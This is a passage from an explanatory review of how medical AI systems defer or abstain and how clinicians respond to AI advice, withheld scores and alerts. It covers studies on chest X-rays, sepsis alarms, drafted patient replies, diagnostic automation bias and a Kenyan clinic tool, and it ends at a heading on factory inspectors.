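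This is good evidence that a simple uncertainty measure can replace learned deferral, but the choice of measure matters, because Monte Carlo dropout lowered accuracy. The experiment included no human readers, and neither learned method used clinicians' decisions. It tested whether deferral leaves the model with easier images, but could not show whether a clinician would do better than the model on the deferred images. The comparison also did not include CoDoC.

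### Deferral with AI guidance

A system can also choose how much help to give the reviewer. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026), a preprint from the University of Oxford, adds a third option to letting the AI decide alone or deferring to a radiologist without help. The system can also defer to a radiologist who sees the AI's output.

Their main dataset, Collab-CXR, contains 324 chest X-rays that radiologists read both with and without AI assistance. The experiment covered 14 findings, such as fractures and an enlarged heart. Two larger datasets contain only real radiologists' unassisted readings, so the researchers simulated the assisted readings and the AI's predictions. The table gives the accuracy of each arrangement.

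| Dataset | AI alone | Radiologists alone | Radiologists with AI | Ordinary deferral | Deferral with optional guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collab-CXR | 92.0% | 91.9% | 92.3% | 92.0% | 97.5% |
| CheXpert (partly simulated) | 91.0% | 90.2% | 90.1% | 95.0% | 98.8% |
| VinDr-CXR (partly simulated) | 93.3% | 94.0% | 93.9% | 95.3% | 96.9% |

On the real readings, ordinary deferral was no better than leaving every case to the AI. With guidance as a third option, accuracy rose to 97.5%, and the system deferred 38.2% of cases.

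The system reached 97.5% when its only input was the type of finding in question, and adding image data brought no improvement. With only that input, it has to make the same choice about a given finding on every X-ray. For example, it might always leave fractures to the AI and always send another finding to a radiologist. The result therefore suggests that accuracy differs greatly between findings, but it is not evidence that the system can recognise a doubtful X-ray.

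Such a rule might also save less work than the deferral rate suggests. If the 38.2% refers to single findings, it amounts to about 5 of the 14 findings. These would be the same findings on every X-ray, so a radiologist would still have to open every image.

It is also odd that ordinary deferral gained nothing. If accuracy varies so much between findings, choosing the better of the AI and the unassisted radiologists for each one should have helped at least a little. Sun and colleagues suspect that the system overfitted by learning accidental features of a small dataset. Overfitting could also have inflated or reduced other results.

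Different radiologists had read different X-rays, so the researchers pooled the readings for each image into a single opinion. This gave them enough data to train the system, but a hospital would defer to one radiologist, who may be less accurate than the pool and have different strengths. On the two larger datasets, the researchers made the accuracy of the simulated AI and the assisted readings depend on the finding, which built in the kind of difference that the system exploits. Offering AI help only where it improves the reading is promising, but 324 X-rays with pooled readings are not enough to establish how large the gain would be.

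### COMPOSER: a sepsis alarm that can withhold its score

A sepsis alarm has to judge each patient again and again, often with incomplete data. COMPOSER, developed at the University of California San Diego, estimates every hour whether a patient is about to develop sepsis, and gives no estimate if the patient's data look too unfamiliar. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, describe how it decides this with a method called conformal prediction:

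1. The developers choose two reference sets of patient-hours from the training data, one with sepsis and one without. They select them by how much data is missing and how wrong the model was.
2. For a new patient-hour, a network condenses the vital signs, laboratory results and other data into a short list of numbers, *x*.
3. The software calculates how unusual *x* is compared with the examples *xⱼ* in each set, using the formula *η* = −Σ cos(*x*, *xⱼ*). The cosine is close to 1 when two lists have a similar pattern, so a higher *η* means a more unusual patient.
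4. It calculates *p*, the share of examples in the set that are at least as unusual as the new patient.
5. If *p* is above 0.05 for either set, the model estimates the risk of sepsis. If not, it labels the hour "indeterminate" and gives no estimate.

Suppose each set contains 1,000 examples. If 30 of the sepsis examples and 120 of the others are at least as unusual as the new patient, the values of *p* are 0.03 and 0.12, and the model gives a risk score. If only 40 of the others were at least as unusual, both values would be below 0.05 and the hour would be indeterminate.

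This checks whether the patient resembles earlier ones, which is a form of epistemic uncertainty, but not whether the risk score is right. A patient with sepsis whose measurements look like those of many healthy patients would pass the check and could get a low score. The 5% limit also does not mean 95% of scores are correct.

In data on 515,720 patients from two health systems, the software labelled about 20% of hours without sepsis and 8% of hours with sepsis as indeterminate. If new patients resembled the reference sets, no more than about 5% should fail the test. The rates are probably higher because the developers chose the reference sets partly for their complete data, while real records often have gaps.

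When COMPOSER labels a sepsis patient's data indeterminate, it can usually assess the patient again an hour later. Typically, it rejected every relevant hour for only about 1% of sepsis patients. In the second health system's intensive care unit, it raised 85.5% fewer false alarms than a simpler neural network, which in a 20-bed unit would mean about one an hour instead of six. Shashikumar and colleagues credit the indeterminate label, but the label may explain only part of the reduction because COMPOSER, unlike the simpler network, also gives less weight to old measurements.

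### Who learns that a case is indeterminate

COMPOSER abstains but does not defer. Gabriel Wardi, one of its developers, told Physician's Weekly that an indeterminate result is like an unsure physician waiting for more data before deciding. But a physician can order a test, while the software only waits for whatever data arrive next. The 2021 paper acknowledges that it is not obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate case differently from a low-risk one. It suggests separate categories, such as one for patients with many missing values, who might need more laboratory tests.

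The version in use at two San Diego emergency departments sends its alerts to nurses. According to *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024), an alert appears when a nurse opens the chart of a patient whose score is above the threshold. The nurse can answer that she suspects no infection, that treatment is already under way, or that she will notify a doctor immediately. The paper describes no alert for indeterminate hours. A nurse would then see no alert whether the model had found a low risk or had abstained. Abstaining could do harm if she takes the missing alert as reassurance.

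### Mortality before and after COMPOSER

Boussina and colleagues compared 5,065 sepsis patients from the 23 months before the alerts started in December 2022 with 1,152 from the five months afterwards. In-hospital mortality was 9.5% with the alerts. A statistical model based on the earlier period, adjusted for season, patient numbers, age and severity of illness, predicted 11.4% (95% confidence interval 9.8% to 13.0%) without them. The difference of 1.9 percentage points corresponds to 22 fewer deaths.

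More than half of this difference comes from the model's prediction that mortality would rise. Actual mortality was 10.3% before the alerts, only 0.8 points higher than afterwards. The adjustment is reasonable because the later period was mostly winter, when sepsis patients tend to do worse. But the result depends on how well the model predicted mortality that winter, and there was no comparison hospital to check it against.

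The fall in mortality was significant at only one of the two sites, but other evidence supports a real effect. Patients received the full set of recommended sepsis treatments in 53.4% of cases, compared with a predicted 48.4%, and they received antibiotics earlier when nurses said they would notify a doctor. However, nurses may have been more likely to notify doctors about the most obviously ill patients, who would have received antibiotics sooner anyway.

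The alerts could also have changed which patients counted as having sepsis, because the definition included only patients whose doctors ordered blood cultures and gave antibiotics for at least four days. If alerts led doctors to treat milder infections, mortality among patients counted as having sepsis would fall even if the alerts saved no lives. The number of sepsis patients rose from about 7.2 to 7.9 a day, which fits this explanation but could also be a winter increase. Severity at onset was about the same in both periods, which is evidence against the first explanation.

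The study's results are encouraging for the alarm as a whole, but they cannot show whether abstaining contributed, because no group received the same alarm without the indeterminate label. The study does not report outcomes for patients the software declined to score. It also did not examine patients without sepsis, who might have received unnecessary antibiotics.

### Sending uncertain sepsis cases to a language model

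A later version, COMPOSER-LLM, sends some doubtful cases to a second AI system. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) treats scores between 0.5 and 0.75 as highly uncertain. For patients with these scores, a language model searches the clinical notes for signs of sepsis and of 18 conditions that can resemble it, such as heart failure and pancreatitis. A separate calculation then ranks the possible diagnoses. The system raises an alert if severe sepsis is among the top five and the notes suggest a bacterial infection. Scores above 0.75 trigger an alert directly.

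These uncertain scores, such as 0.6, belong to patients who look familiar but fall near the threshold. Indeterminate patients have no score, so the language model does not solve the problem of what to do with them.

On past data, the share of alerts that were correct rose from 22.6% to 52.9%, while sensitivity hardly changed, at 72.1% compared with 72.9%. The results were similar in a six-week test on current patients, during which nurses saw none of the system's alerts. Both tests included only patients whose score had exceeded 0.5 at least once, so the sensitivity figures exclude sepsis patients whose scores never did.

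The scoring method also favoured the new system. An alert for a patient with sepsis counted as correct if severe sepsis was among the top five diagnoses, but an alert for a patient without sepsis counted as a false alarm only if severe sepsis ranked first. Since a top-five ranking is enough to raise an alert, the count may omit some false alarms.

Even if the improvement is real, the new system changes what the nurse can review. The earlier system alerted her to any score above 0.6. In the new one, the language model can suppress an alert for a patient with a score of 0.7, and she would not know that the case had been uncertain.

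### Deciding as if no AI existed

The simulated benefits of deferral depend on the clinician deciding a deferred case as she would if no AI existed. Dvijotham and colleagues assume that clinician and model interpret each case independently, and they list this among CoDoC's limitations. The decisions in their records came from readers in ordinary screening, who did not know which exams a model would have found difficult.

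When the AI defers an exam, a radiologist who knows how the system works can infer that it classified the exam as neither clearly normal nor clearly cancerous. In the invented CoDoC example, cancer is also more common in the exams she reads (1.8%) than in all exams (1%). She might therefore look more carefully, or she might take the lack of a clear warning as a sign that little is wrong.

A small change in clinicians' decisions could remove much of the benefit. In the example, clinicians find 30 of the 40 cancers in the deferred exams. If they found only 25, the combined system would detect 80 cancers, as many as the AI alone and one fewer than the clinicians alone, although it would still cause fewer false positives. CoDoC would keep deferring the same range of scores until someone refitted it with the new decisions.

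The Oxford data only partly avoid this problem. The radiologists who read with assistance saw real AI output, but no system had selected those X-rays as ones where assistance was likely to help. For COMPOSER, the equivalent assumption is that nurses and doctors stay as alert during an indeterminate hour as they would without the software. Researchers cannot test either assumption with stored records, but they can with an experiment in which hospital clinicians learn that a model has abstained.

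## Hospital clinicians told that the model has abstained

In a study first posted in August 2025 and since revised, researchers at the University of Michigan tested whether clinicians who know that a model has abstained decide as well as they do without AI. Miliard reports in *JAMA research* that in an earlier experiment by the same group, clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell by more than 11% when they saw systematically biased predictions, and that explanations did not protect them. If clinicians cannot recognise a bad prediction even with an explanation, hiding doubtful predictions may be safer.

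### Nine patients and three possible causes

The 259 clinicians came from nine US states, and nearly all practised hospital medicine. Most were senior physicians, and about a quarter were physician assistants or nurse practitioners, whose training is shorter. In an online survey, each assessed nine patients drawn from 45 real cases of acute respiratory failure. The possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), and a patient could have one, several or none.

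For each patient, the clinician read the history, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray, rated how likely each cause was, and chose treatments. Antibiotics were correct for pneumonia, intravenous diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's full record to determine the true diagnoses.

Every clinician assessed the first three patients without AI. For the other six, a model gave each cause a score from 0 to 100, where 50 or more was a prediction that the cause was present. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score and 134 to see a selective version. In that version, a message that the tool deferred to the clinician replaced 28 of the 135 scores, and about 25 of those 28 were wrong. The patient's other scores stayed on the screen. Clinicians in this group first had to confirm that a deferral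 did not indicate whether the patient had the condition and that they should assess this themselves.

### Fewer unnecessary treatments, but just as many missed ones

The table gives the results for the 28 predictions that the selective version withheld.

| | Without AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatments (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
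| Missed treatments (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| False-positive diagnoses | 28% | 44% | 21% |
| Missed diagnoses | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Seeing the mostly wrong scores lowered clinicians' treatment accuracy by 12 percentage points, and withholding the scores recovered 5 of those points. Unnecessary treatments fell almost to the level without AI, but clinicians still missed needed treatments as often as when they saw the scores. Each rate was estimated with a separate statistical model, so the rates of unnecessary and missed treatments do not add up exactly to the overall error rate.

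These 28 were also harder cases for the clinicians. Without AI, they made the correct treatment decision for 62% of them, compared with 76% of the other 107 predictions, which the model mostly got right. The clinicians therefore shared some of the model's weaknesses, and they probably corrected fewer of its errors after the model abstained than they would have without AI.

Clinicians who saw selective scores nevertheless did best overall. On the 107 mostly correct predictions, treatment accuracy was 76% without AI, 81% with all scores and 83% with selective scores. Weighting the two sets of predictions by size gives about 73%, 75% and 77%, respectively.

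### Why hiding a score does not prevent a miss

A hypothetical patient has pneumonia and heart failure but not COPD. The model correctly gives pneumonia a high score of 85, but it wrongly scores COPD high, at 70, and heart failure low, at 20. A clinician who trusts all three scores prescribes antibiotics, adds steroids the patient does not need, and leaves out the diuretics for the heart failure.

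In the selective version, she sees the 85 for pneumonia and two deferrals. Without the 70, she has less reason to suspect COPD, so she does not give steroids. Without the 20, she has less reason to rule out heart failure, but nothing prompts her to look for it because pneumonia already explains the patient's breathlessness. She prescribes antibiotics and again leaves out the diuretics. With no scores, she would have had to work through the three causes herself and might have noticed the swollen legs.

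The researchers suggest that the scores still on display make those causes come to mind more easily, an effect called availability bias. They also suggest that clinicians may take a deferral as a sign that the condition is absent, even though they had confirmed that it isn't one. That would make them less willing to diagnose the withheld causes, which fits the results. False positives were 7 points lower than without AI and missed diagnoses were 7 points higher, but neither change was statistically significant.

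Availability bias and misreading the deferral would both increase misses, so the results cannot distinguish between them. An experiment could do so by withholding all three scores for some patients, because misreading the deferral would still increase misses but availability bias would not.

A third suggestion is that abstention makes a case seem difficult and leads clinicians to reason more slowly and analytically, which some research associates with more diagnostic errors. Clinicians rated these cases as harder after a deferral, but the average rating rose only from 1.17 to 1.27 on a four-point scale. It is also unclear why slower reasoning would increase only missed diagnoses.

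### How strong the evidence is

The difference in treatment accuracy between 55% and 62% was not statistically significant, but the confidence intervals were wide (40% to 69% and 47% to 75%), so abstention could still do real harm. The rise in missed treatments from 31% to 42% was significant. But the researchers had chosen the size of the study to test diagnostic accuracy, and on that measure clinicians did almost as well after a deferral as without AI. The rise in missed treatments is therefore a secondary result that needs confirmation, and no one appears to have replicated it with clinicians yet.

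Another weakness is that everyone assessed patients without AI first, so tiredness could explain part of the later rise in missed treatments. Tiredness cannot explain the similar rates in the two AI groups (41% and 42%), since both saw their scores at the same stage.

Written cases also leave out much of what protects a patient in hospital. The clinicians took about 20 minutes to complete the whole survey. At a bedside, a doctor who was unsure about heart failure could order an ultrasound of the heart, or give a diuretic and see whether it helped. She might reasonably start antibiotics while waiting for a test result. The experiment would count those antibiotics as unnecessary treatment if the patient turned out not to have pneumonia.

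The experiment differs most from a working system in how the researchers chose which scores to withhold. They used the true diagnoses, which a hospital does not have when the patient arrives. They still left about 10 wrong scores among the 107 on display, but about nine in ten of the scores they withheld were wrong, and a real uncertainty signal is unlikely to match that.

*Real-world evaluation of an OCT-based AI decision-support system for neovascular AMD activity* describes a model that reads retinal scans to judge whether a patient needs an injection in the eye. The model gave no recommendation when it estimated the probability of an injection at between 20% and 80%. This sent 89 of 412 exams to people, including 36 of the model's 61 errors. The model would have been right about the other 53, or 60% of the deferred exams.

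Withholding a correct score deprives clinicians of help. In the Michigan experiment, withholding the mostly wrong scores improved treatment accuracy by 5 points compared with showing them, and showing the mostly correct ones improved it by 5 points compared with no AI. If clinicians lost those 5 points whenever the system hid a correct score, abstention would help only if more than half of the hidden scores were wrong. For diagnosis, the same calculation gives a threshold of 40%, which is about the share of withheld outputs that were wrong in the retinal study. A hospital using an uncertainty signal of that quality could therefore see little or no benefit from abstention.

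*An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction in Multimodal Clinical Condition* (Lechuga Lopez, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) found that abstention could substantially lower performance on intensive-care data in which patients could have several conditions, because the models' confidence was badly calibrated for some conditions. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions can improve human-artificial intelligence* (Vanderbilt University, 2026) describes an alternative in which an auditing process identifies the predictions to withhold.

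### Differences in training and experience with AI

Physician assistants and nurse practitioners followed wrong scores more than physicians did, and they benefited more when the system withheld those scores. Their treatment accuracy was 66% without AI, 48% with the wrong scores and 61% when the system deferred instead. Physicians' accuracy was 62%, 52% and 54%, so withholding wrong scores hardly improved their treatment decisions.

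The rise in missed treatments occurred mainly among the 181 clinicians who had not used AI at work. They missed 30% of needed treatments without AI and 43% after a deferral. Among the 78 who had used it, the rate rose from 35% to 37%. Experience may teach clinicians what a deferral means, and the researchers think formal training could reduce the problem. But the groups were too small for significance tests. Those who had used AI were also older and more often physicians, so experience with AI may not explain the difference.

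### What the message contains

Telling people that a model has deferred can also improve their decisions. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), Bondi, Koster and colleagues asked 198 people recruited online whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Each person judged 80 photographs that a model had been unsure about, 20 with each of four messages. The model's answers were right for half of the photographs.

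| Message with the photograph | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The model deferred | 61.9% |
| The model's prediction | About 56% |
| The model deferred, with its prediction | About 59% |

The two approximate figures are calculated from averages in the paper. Telling people that the model had deferred improved their accuracy, and showing them its uncertain prediction lowered it. Bondi and colleagues suspect that people took the deferral as a sign that the photograph was difficult, and so concentrated harder. The Michigan researchers proposed a similar change in thinking to explain why clinicians did worse, so neither explanation is secure.

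A difference between the two tasks could explain the results. Each wildlife photograph needed one answer, so a person got either the model's whole output or none of it. A Michigan clinician usually saw scores for some causes and deferrals for others, which could direct her attention to the wrong disease. The studies also measured different things. The main wildlife results combine overlooked animals with false sightings, so they could hide a shift from one error to the other.

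Even in the wildlife task, the notice of deferral seems to have helped mainly on photographs that the model had classified correctly, and may not have corrected the model's mistakes. On photographs that the model had classified wrongly, people were right about half the time, as if guessing, but only 41.9% of the time when they saw the wrong prediction without the notice.

Bondi and colleagues do not expect their results to hold for every task or level of expertise. Two wildlife experts who took the same test, however, also did better with the notice. The Michigan clinicians all saw the same kind of message, so that experiment cannot show whether different wording would have prevented missed treatments. A message that asked the clinician to assess heart failure before choosing a treatment might work better than one that only reported that the model had deferred.

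### Effects that build up over many cases

Abstention may also change how people treat the advice they still get. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had people make personal-finance decisions with an AI that either always gave advice or sometimes withheld it at random. The advice was equally good in both groups, and participants were never told whether their decisions were right. People who considered themselves experts accepted more advice from the AI that sometimes abstained, while others tended to accept less.

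Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to the effort of repeatedly comparing the AI's advice with one's own judgment. Self-described experts find that tiring, so they welcome fewer interruptions, while less confident people lose help they were relying on. There was no such split in the Michigan study. Both physicians and less extensively trained clinicians did about 2 points better on the mostly correct predictions in the selective version, but the researchers did not ask them how expert they felt.

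If abstention makes experts more willing to accept advice, they may also accept more of the model's confident errors, which are still shown to them. The finance experiment could not test this because all of its advice was appropriate.

The mix of deferred cases can affect a reviewer too. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) ran three deferral methods on chest X-rays, about 3% of which showed a collapsed lung. When the methods deferred a tenth of all images, they deferred 38% to 48% of those with a collapsed lung. At those rates, about one in seven deferred images would show the condition.

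The researchers then had 226 people without special training sort 150 deferred pictures of galaxies into two types. When one type dominated, people made more mistakes on that type, whichever it was. They may have expected a more even mix and begun to doubt a long run of identical answers, as students do in multiple-choice exams. The same effect would cause more false alarms on the chest X-rays, where most patients were healthy, and more missed disease if a system deferred mostly sick patients. Radiologists may not react in the same way. In the Swedish test by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, they seemed to become more willing to recall women when half of the mammograms showed cancer.

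## Physicians checking drafts and advice from language models

In the Michigan experiment, clinicians saw a message identifying which predictions the system had withheld. A language model usually gives a physician a finished text without marking the doubtful parts. A wrong dose in an otherwise good letter reads as fluently as the sentences around it.

If a visit note makes 40 factual statements, each with a 0.5% chance of being wrong, the note has about an 18% chance of containing at least one error. Yet a physician has to check 200 statements, on average, to find an error. Omissions are harder to catch because there is no sentence to check. If a discharge summary leaves out a penicillin allergy, the physician will notice only if she remembers it or goes back to the record, and going back takes up much of the time the draft was supposed to save.

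### Drafted replies to patients

Some hospitals use a language model to draft replies to patients' messages in an online portal. A clinician then edits, discards or sends each draft. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such drafts. Most used simulated or de-identified messages, and raters often found the drafts as good as clinicians' replies. In live pilots, however, few clinicians used the drafts, and nearly all drafts needed editing. The drafts were also longer than clinicians' replies. Many clinicians felt that the drafts lightened their work, but measured time savings were inconsistent.

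*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 healthcare professionals at a large New York health system for about ten months. Overall use of the drafts was 19.4%. Better instructions to the model raised use from 12% to 20%. The system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, so it gave staff more text to read.

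A larger study from 2026 suggests why clinicians reject so many drafts. It analysed 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians at a rural health system (Patient Care Online, 2026). Dartmouth's own account of the study, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), reports that drafts can contain errors and unnecessary details, and that physicians may need longer to edit a reply than to write one. When editing takes longer, a physician who uses the draft can save time only by reading it less carefully.

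None of these figures measures how many errors reach patients. A physician who edits a draft may shorten it and soften its tone but leave a wrong dose in place. Low use is also a poor measure, because physicians may discard clumsy drafts and send the ones that read well, whether or not they are correct. To measure the share of errors that reviewers correct, researchers need drafts whose errors they already know.

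### Wrong diagnostic advice

Qazi, Ali and colleagues, researchers in Pakistan, created such a test for diagnosis in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They recruited 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using conventional references and, if they wished, advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half got the model's advice unchanged. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases.

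Physicians with unchanged advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unchanged advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

These averages appear to cover all six cases. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, physicians lost about 28 points on those three. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so physicians who read the wrong advice probably lost even more.

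As in the Cologne mammography experiment, though, the gap combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of correct advice. No group worked without the model, so the trial cannot show whether wrong advice was worse than none. It also had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. The trial does show that 20 hours of training did not make physicians reliable at catching errors, even when they were free to ignore the model.

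Qazi and colleagues then tested a countermeasure in a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026. All 72 physicians had AI training and received advice from a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, with significant errors in three of six cases. One group also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour for each piece of advice. Each rating was an average from three language models of different families.

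The group with the ratings scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This result is some of the better evidence that an uncertainty signal can help a reviewer, because the researchers assigned the signal at random and measured physicians' own decisions. But the physicians saw the benchmark figure and the ratings together, so the trial does not show the effect of either one alone.

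Planted errors may also be unusually easy for other models to detect. When a model makes its own mistake, the other three may make the same one and rate the advice as accurate. Ratings from other models therefore need testing on errors that models make naturally.

### What a citation does to a physician's judgment

Physicians can benefit greatly from a language model and still be poor at rejecting its mistakes. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians gave 736 answers both unaided and with a model's help. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the model. Helpful changes outnumbered harmful ones by nearly five to one, which implies that roughly 110 wrong answers were corrected and 23 correct ones were made wrong.

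In the same study, supporting citations made physicians more likely to follow the model's advice, whether it was right or wrong. When physicians were wrong and the model was right, they adopted its advice 34% of the time without a citation and 77% of the time with one. When physicians were right and the model was wrong, they resisted its advice 92% of the time without a citation but only 35% of the time with one.

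Whether this helps depends on how often the model is right when the two disagree. Take 100 disagreements in which one of them is right:

| Model right in | Physician's final answer correct, no citation | Physician's final answer correct, with citation |
|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 | 46 | 69 |
| 57 of 100 | 59 | 59 |
| 40 of 100 | 69 | 52 |

At these rates, citations improve decisions only if the model is right in more than about 57% of disagreements. A system that sends physicians its doubtful answers is sending those that are more often wrong, so citations could do more harm there than in ordinary use. The calculation assumes that the citations caused the change, but some of the difference may come from the kinds of question for which the model found a source.

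Forming an opinion before seeing the advice may not solve the problem either. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians used AI as either a first or a second opinion. Both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but neither was clearly better than the AI alone. If physicians working with a model do no better than the model, they change roughly as many correct answers to wrong ones as they fix. The trial did not select cases by uncertainty, so physicians might add more on cases where the model does badly.

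### Penda Health: the model checks the clinician

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a language model to review the clinician's work. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a supervised internship. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how the tool, AI Consult, works:

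1. The clinician finishes a field in the electronic record, such as the patient's history, diagnosis or medicines, and moves to the next one.
2. The software sends everything she has written so far to the model, together with a summary of relevant guidelines and examples of good and bad decisions.
3. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concern. Yellow appears as a bell, which she may open or ignore. Red opens a window that she must acknowledge before she can continue.
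4. She can change her decision or leave it. If she changes it, the model checks again. A visit counts as "left in red" if the last check in any category is still red.

Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. The model also raised too many alerts because it kept flagging gaps in the patient's history that clinicians had no time to fill, so the team made the threshold for those alerts more lenient.

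WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a clinical officer who credits the tool with helping her notice an infant's heart murmur, which she said she would have missed on any other day. A specialist confirmed a heart defect.

In the first study, Penda randomly assigned half of the clinicians at 15 clinics to use the tool. Independent physicians, who did not know which clinicians had it, rated the records of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 48% and 55%. Many errors remained, either because the model did not raise them or because the clinician did not act. The tool used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

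The raters could judge only what clinicians had written down. The model reads the same notes and prompts clinicians to complete them, so some of the improvement may reflect better record-keeping. The largest reduction, 32%, was in history-taking errors.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a later randomised trial by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, measured outcomes for 9,691 patients enrolled at 16 Penda clinics in 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

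The unadjusted rate was slightly higher with the tool, so any estimated benefit comes from the adjustment. Adjustment was sensible because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. At one clinic, for example, the analysis included 329 patients with the tool and 24 without it. Independent reviewers attributed no serious adverse event to the tool. The notes were again better, but the trial found no difference in antibiotic or malaria prescribing or in the diagnosis of high blood pressure.

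### Alerts that clinicians ignored

An expert panel in the trial also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and how clinicians responded. The table combines the counts in the trial's flow diagram:

| Panel's rating of the model's advice | Alerts | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 918 | 180 | 532 | 206 |
| Neutral | 40 | 6 | 25 | 9 |
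| Somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate | 42 | 9 | 16 | 17 |
| All alerts | 1,000 | 195 | 573 | 232 |

Clinicians ignored 22% of the good advice and 40% of the bad, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. But they fully followed 9 of the 42 bad suggestions. The panel considered clinicians justified in 18 of the 232 cases in which they ignored the advice, and in 86 of the 573 in which they followed part of it.

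The NHS arbitration panels had much better grounds for overruling their AI than Penda's clinicians did, because most of the disputed flags were false alarms. At Penda, more than nine in ten red alerts contained sound advice. Some Penda clinicians may still have had reasons that the record did not show, such as a patient who could not pay for a test.

Requiring clinicians to acknowledge an alert was not enough to make them act on it. In the first month of the earlier study, clinicians who saw the alerts left only slightly fewer visits in red than colleagues for whom the software logged the alerts without showing them. After Penda appointed colleagues to coach the clinicians and told each one how her left-in-red rate compared with others', the rate fell substantially. The share of visits with an initial red alert also fell, from 45% to 35%, as clinicians wrote fewer notes that triggered one.

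The left-in-red rate measures agreement with the model rather than correct care, so a clinician who drops a correct diagnosis to clear an alert improves her ranking. About 4% of red alerts give poor advice, so greater compliance probably does more good than harm, but with a less accurate model it could do more harm than good.

At Penda, the equivalent of a confident error is a green mark on a wrong decision. Penda added the mark because clinicians were waiting to see whether an alert would appear. The mark made the tool quicker to use, but a clinician who waits for it may also treat it as approval.

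### Can a language model's confidence route cases?

The easiest signal for choosing which of a language model's answers to send for human review is the confidence figure given with each one. In the brain MRI experiment by Sabbaghziarani and colleagues, that figure was a poor predictor of which answers about patients treated for glioma were correct.

Newer models that write out their reasoning before answering did not solve this. One, Qwen3.6-27B, detected 69% of the abnormal slices, but its confidence averaged 95% to 96%. Even if a hospital accepted one wrong answer in five, no limit would have let the model answer more than about 58% of the slices from these patients.

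Part of the difficulty is that models use only a few confidence values. Most gave hundreds of slices the same score, such as 90%, and a confidence limit cannot separate slices with identical scores. Confidence also hardly changed with the size of the abnormality, even for models that detected large abnormalities nearly twice as often as small ones. For two models, accepting every answer of "tumour" regardless of confidence covered more slices at a 20% error rate than any confidence limit did.

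The model's internal probabilities are not an easy substitute because, as Tang and Chen explain, a language model assigns probabilities to pieces of text, not to diagnoses. It might split its probability between "pneumonia", "lobar pneumonia" and "chest infection", although a doctor might treat all three alike. Their own model avoids this problem by choosing from a fixed list of answers. But it also received more detailed training than the model they compared it with, so the list may not fully explain its better calibration. They do not consider the results evidence that the model is ready for clinical use. The method also does not cover free text, so it cannot identify doubtful sentences in a letter or visit note.

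Another option is to let the model choose whether to answer. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) tested three recent models on 50 synthetic patient cases, showing them 25%, 50%, 75% and then all of the evidence. At each stage, the model could give a diagnosis, ask for one more piece of information or defer to a clinician. The instructions did not reveal how much evidence was missing.

The models chose differently in 137 of the 200 situations. When given all the available evidence, Gemini 3.7 Flash gave a diagnosis in 92% of cases, while Qwen 3.8 27B asked for more information in half of them, even though there was no more to provide. GPT 5.6 Terra deferred more often than Gemini. Replacing one of these models with another could therefore greatly change the number of cases that reach a hospital's clinicians, even if its patients and instructions stayed the same.

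Asking for information did not clearly make Qwen's diagnoses safer. Qwen gave a diagnosis 67.6% of the time after choosing the extra item itself, compared with 57.1% after a randomly chosen item. Chance could explain that difference, and the share of correct diagnoses did not reliably improve. Yang and Wu also compared this system with one in which Qwen could only decide or abstain. The option to ask prevented some wrong diagnoses but also some correct ones.

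## Factory inspectors who receive the images a model is unsure of

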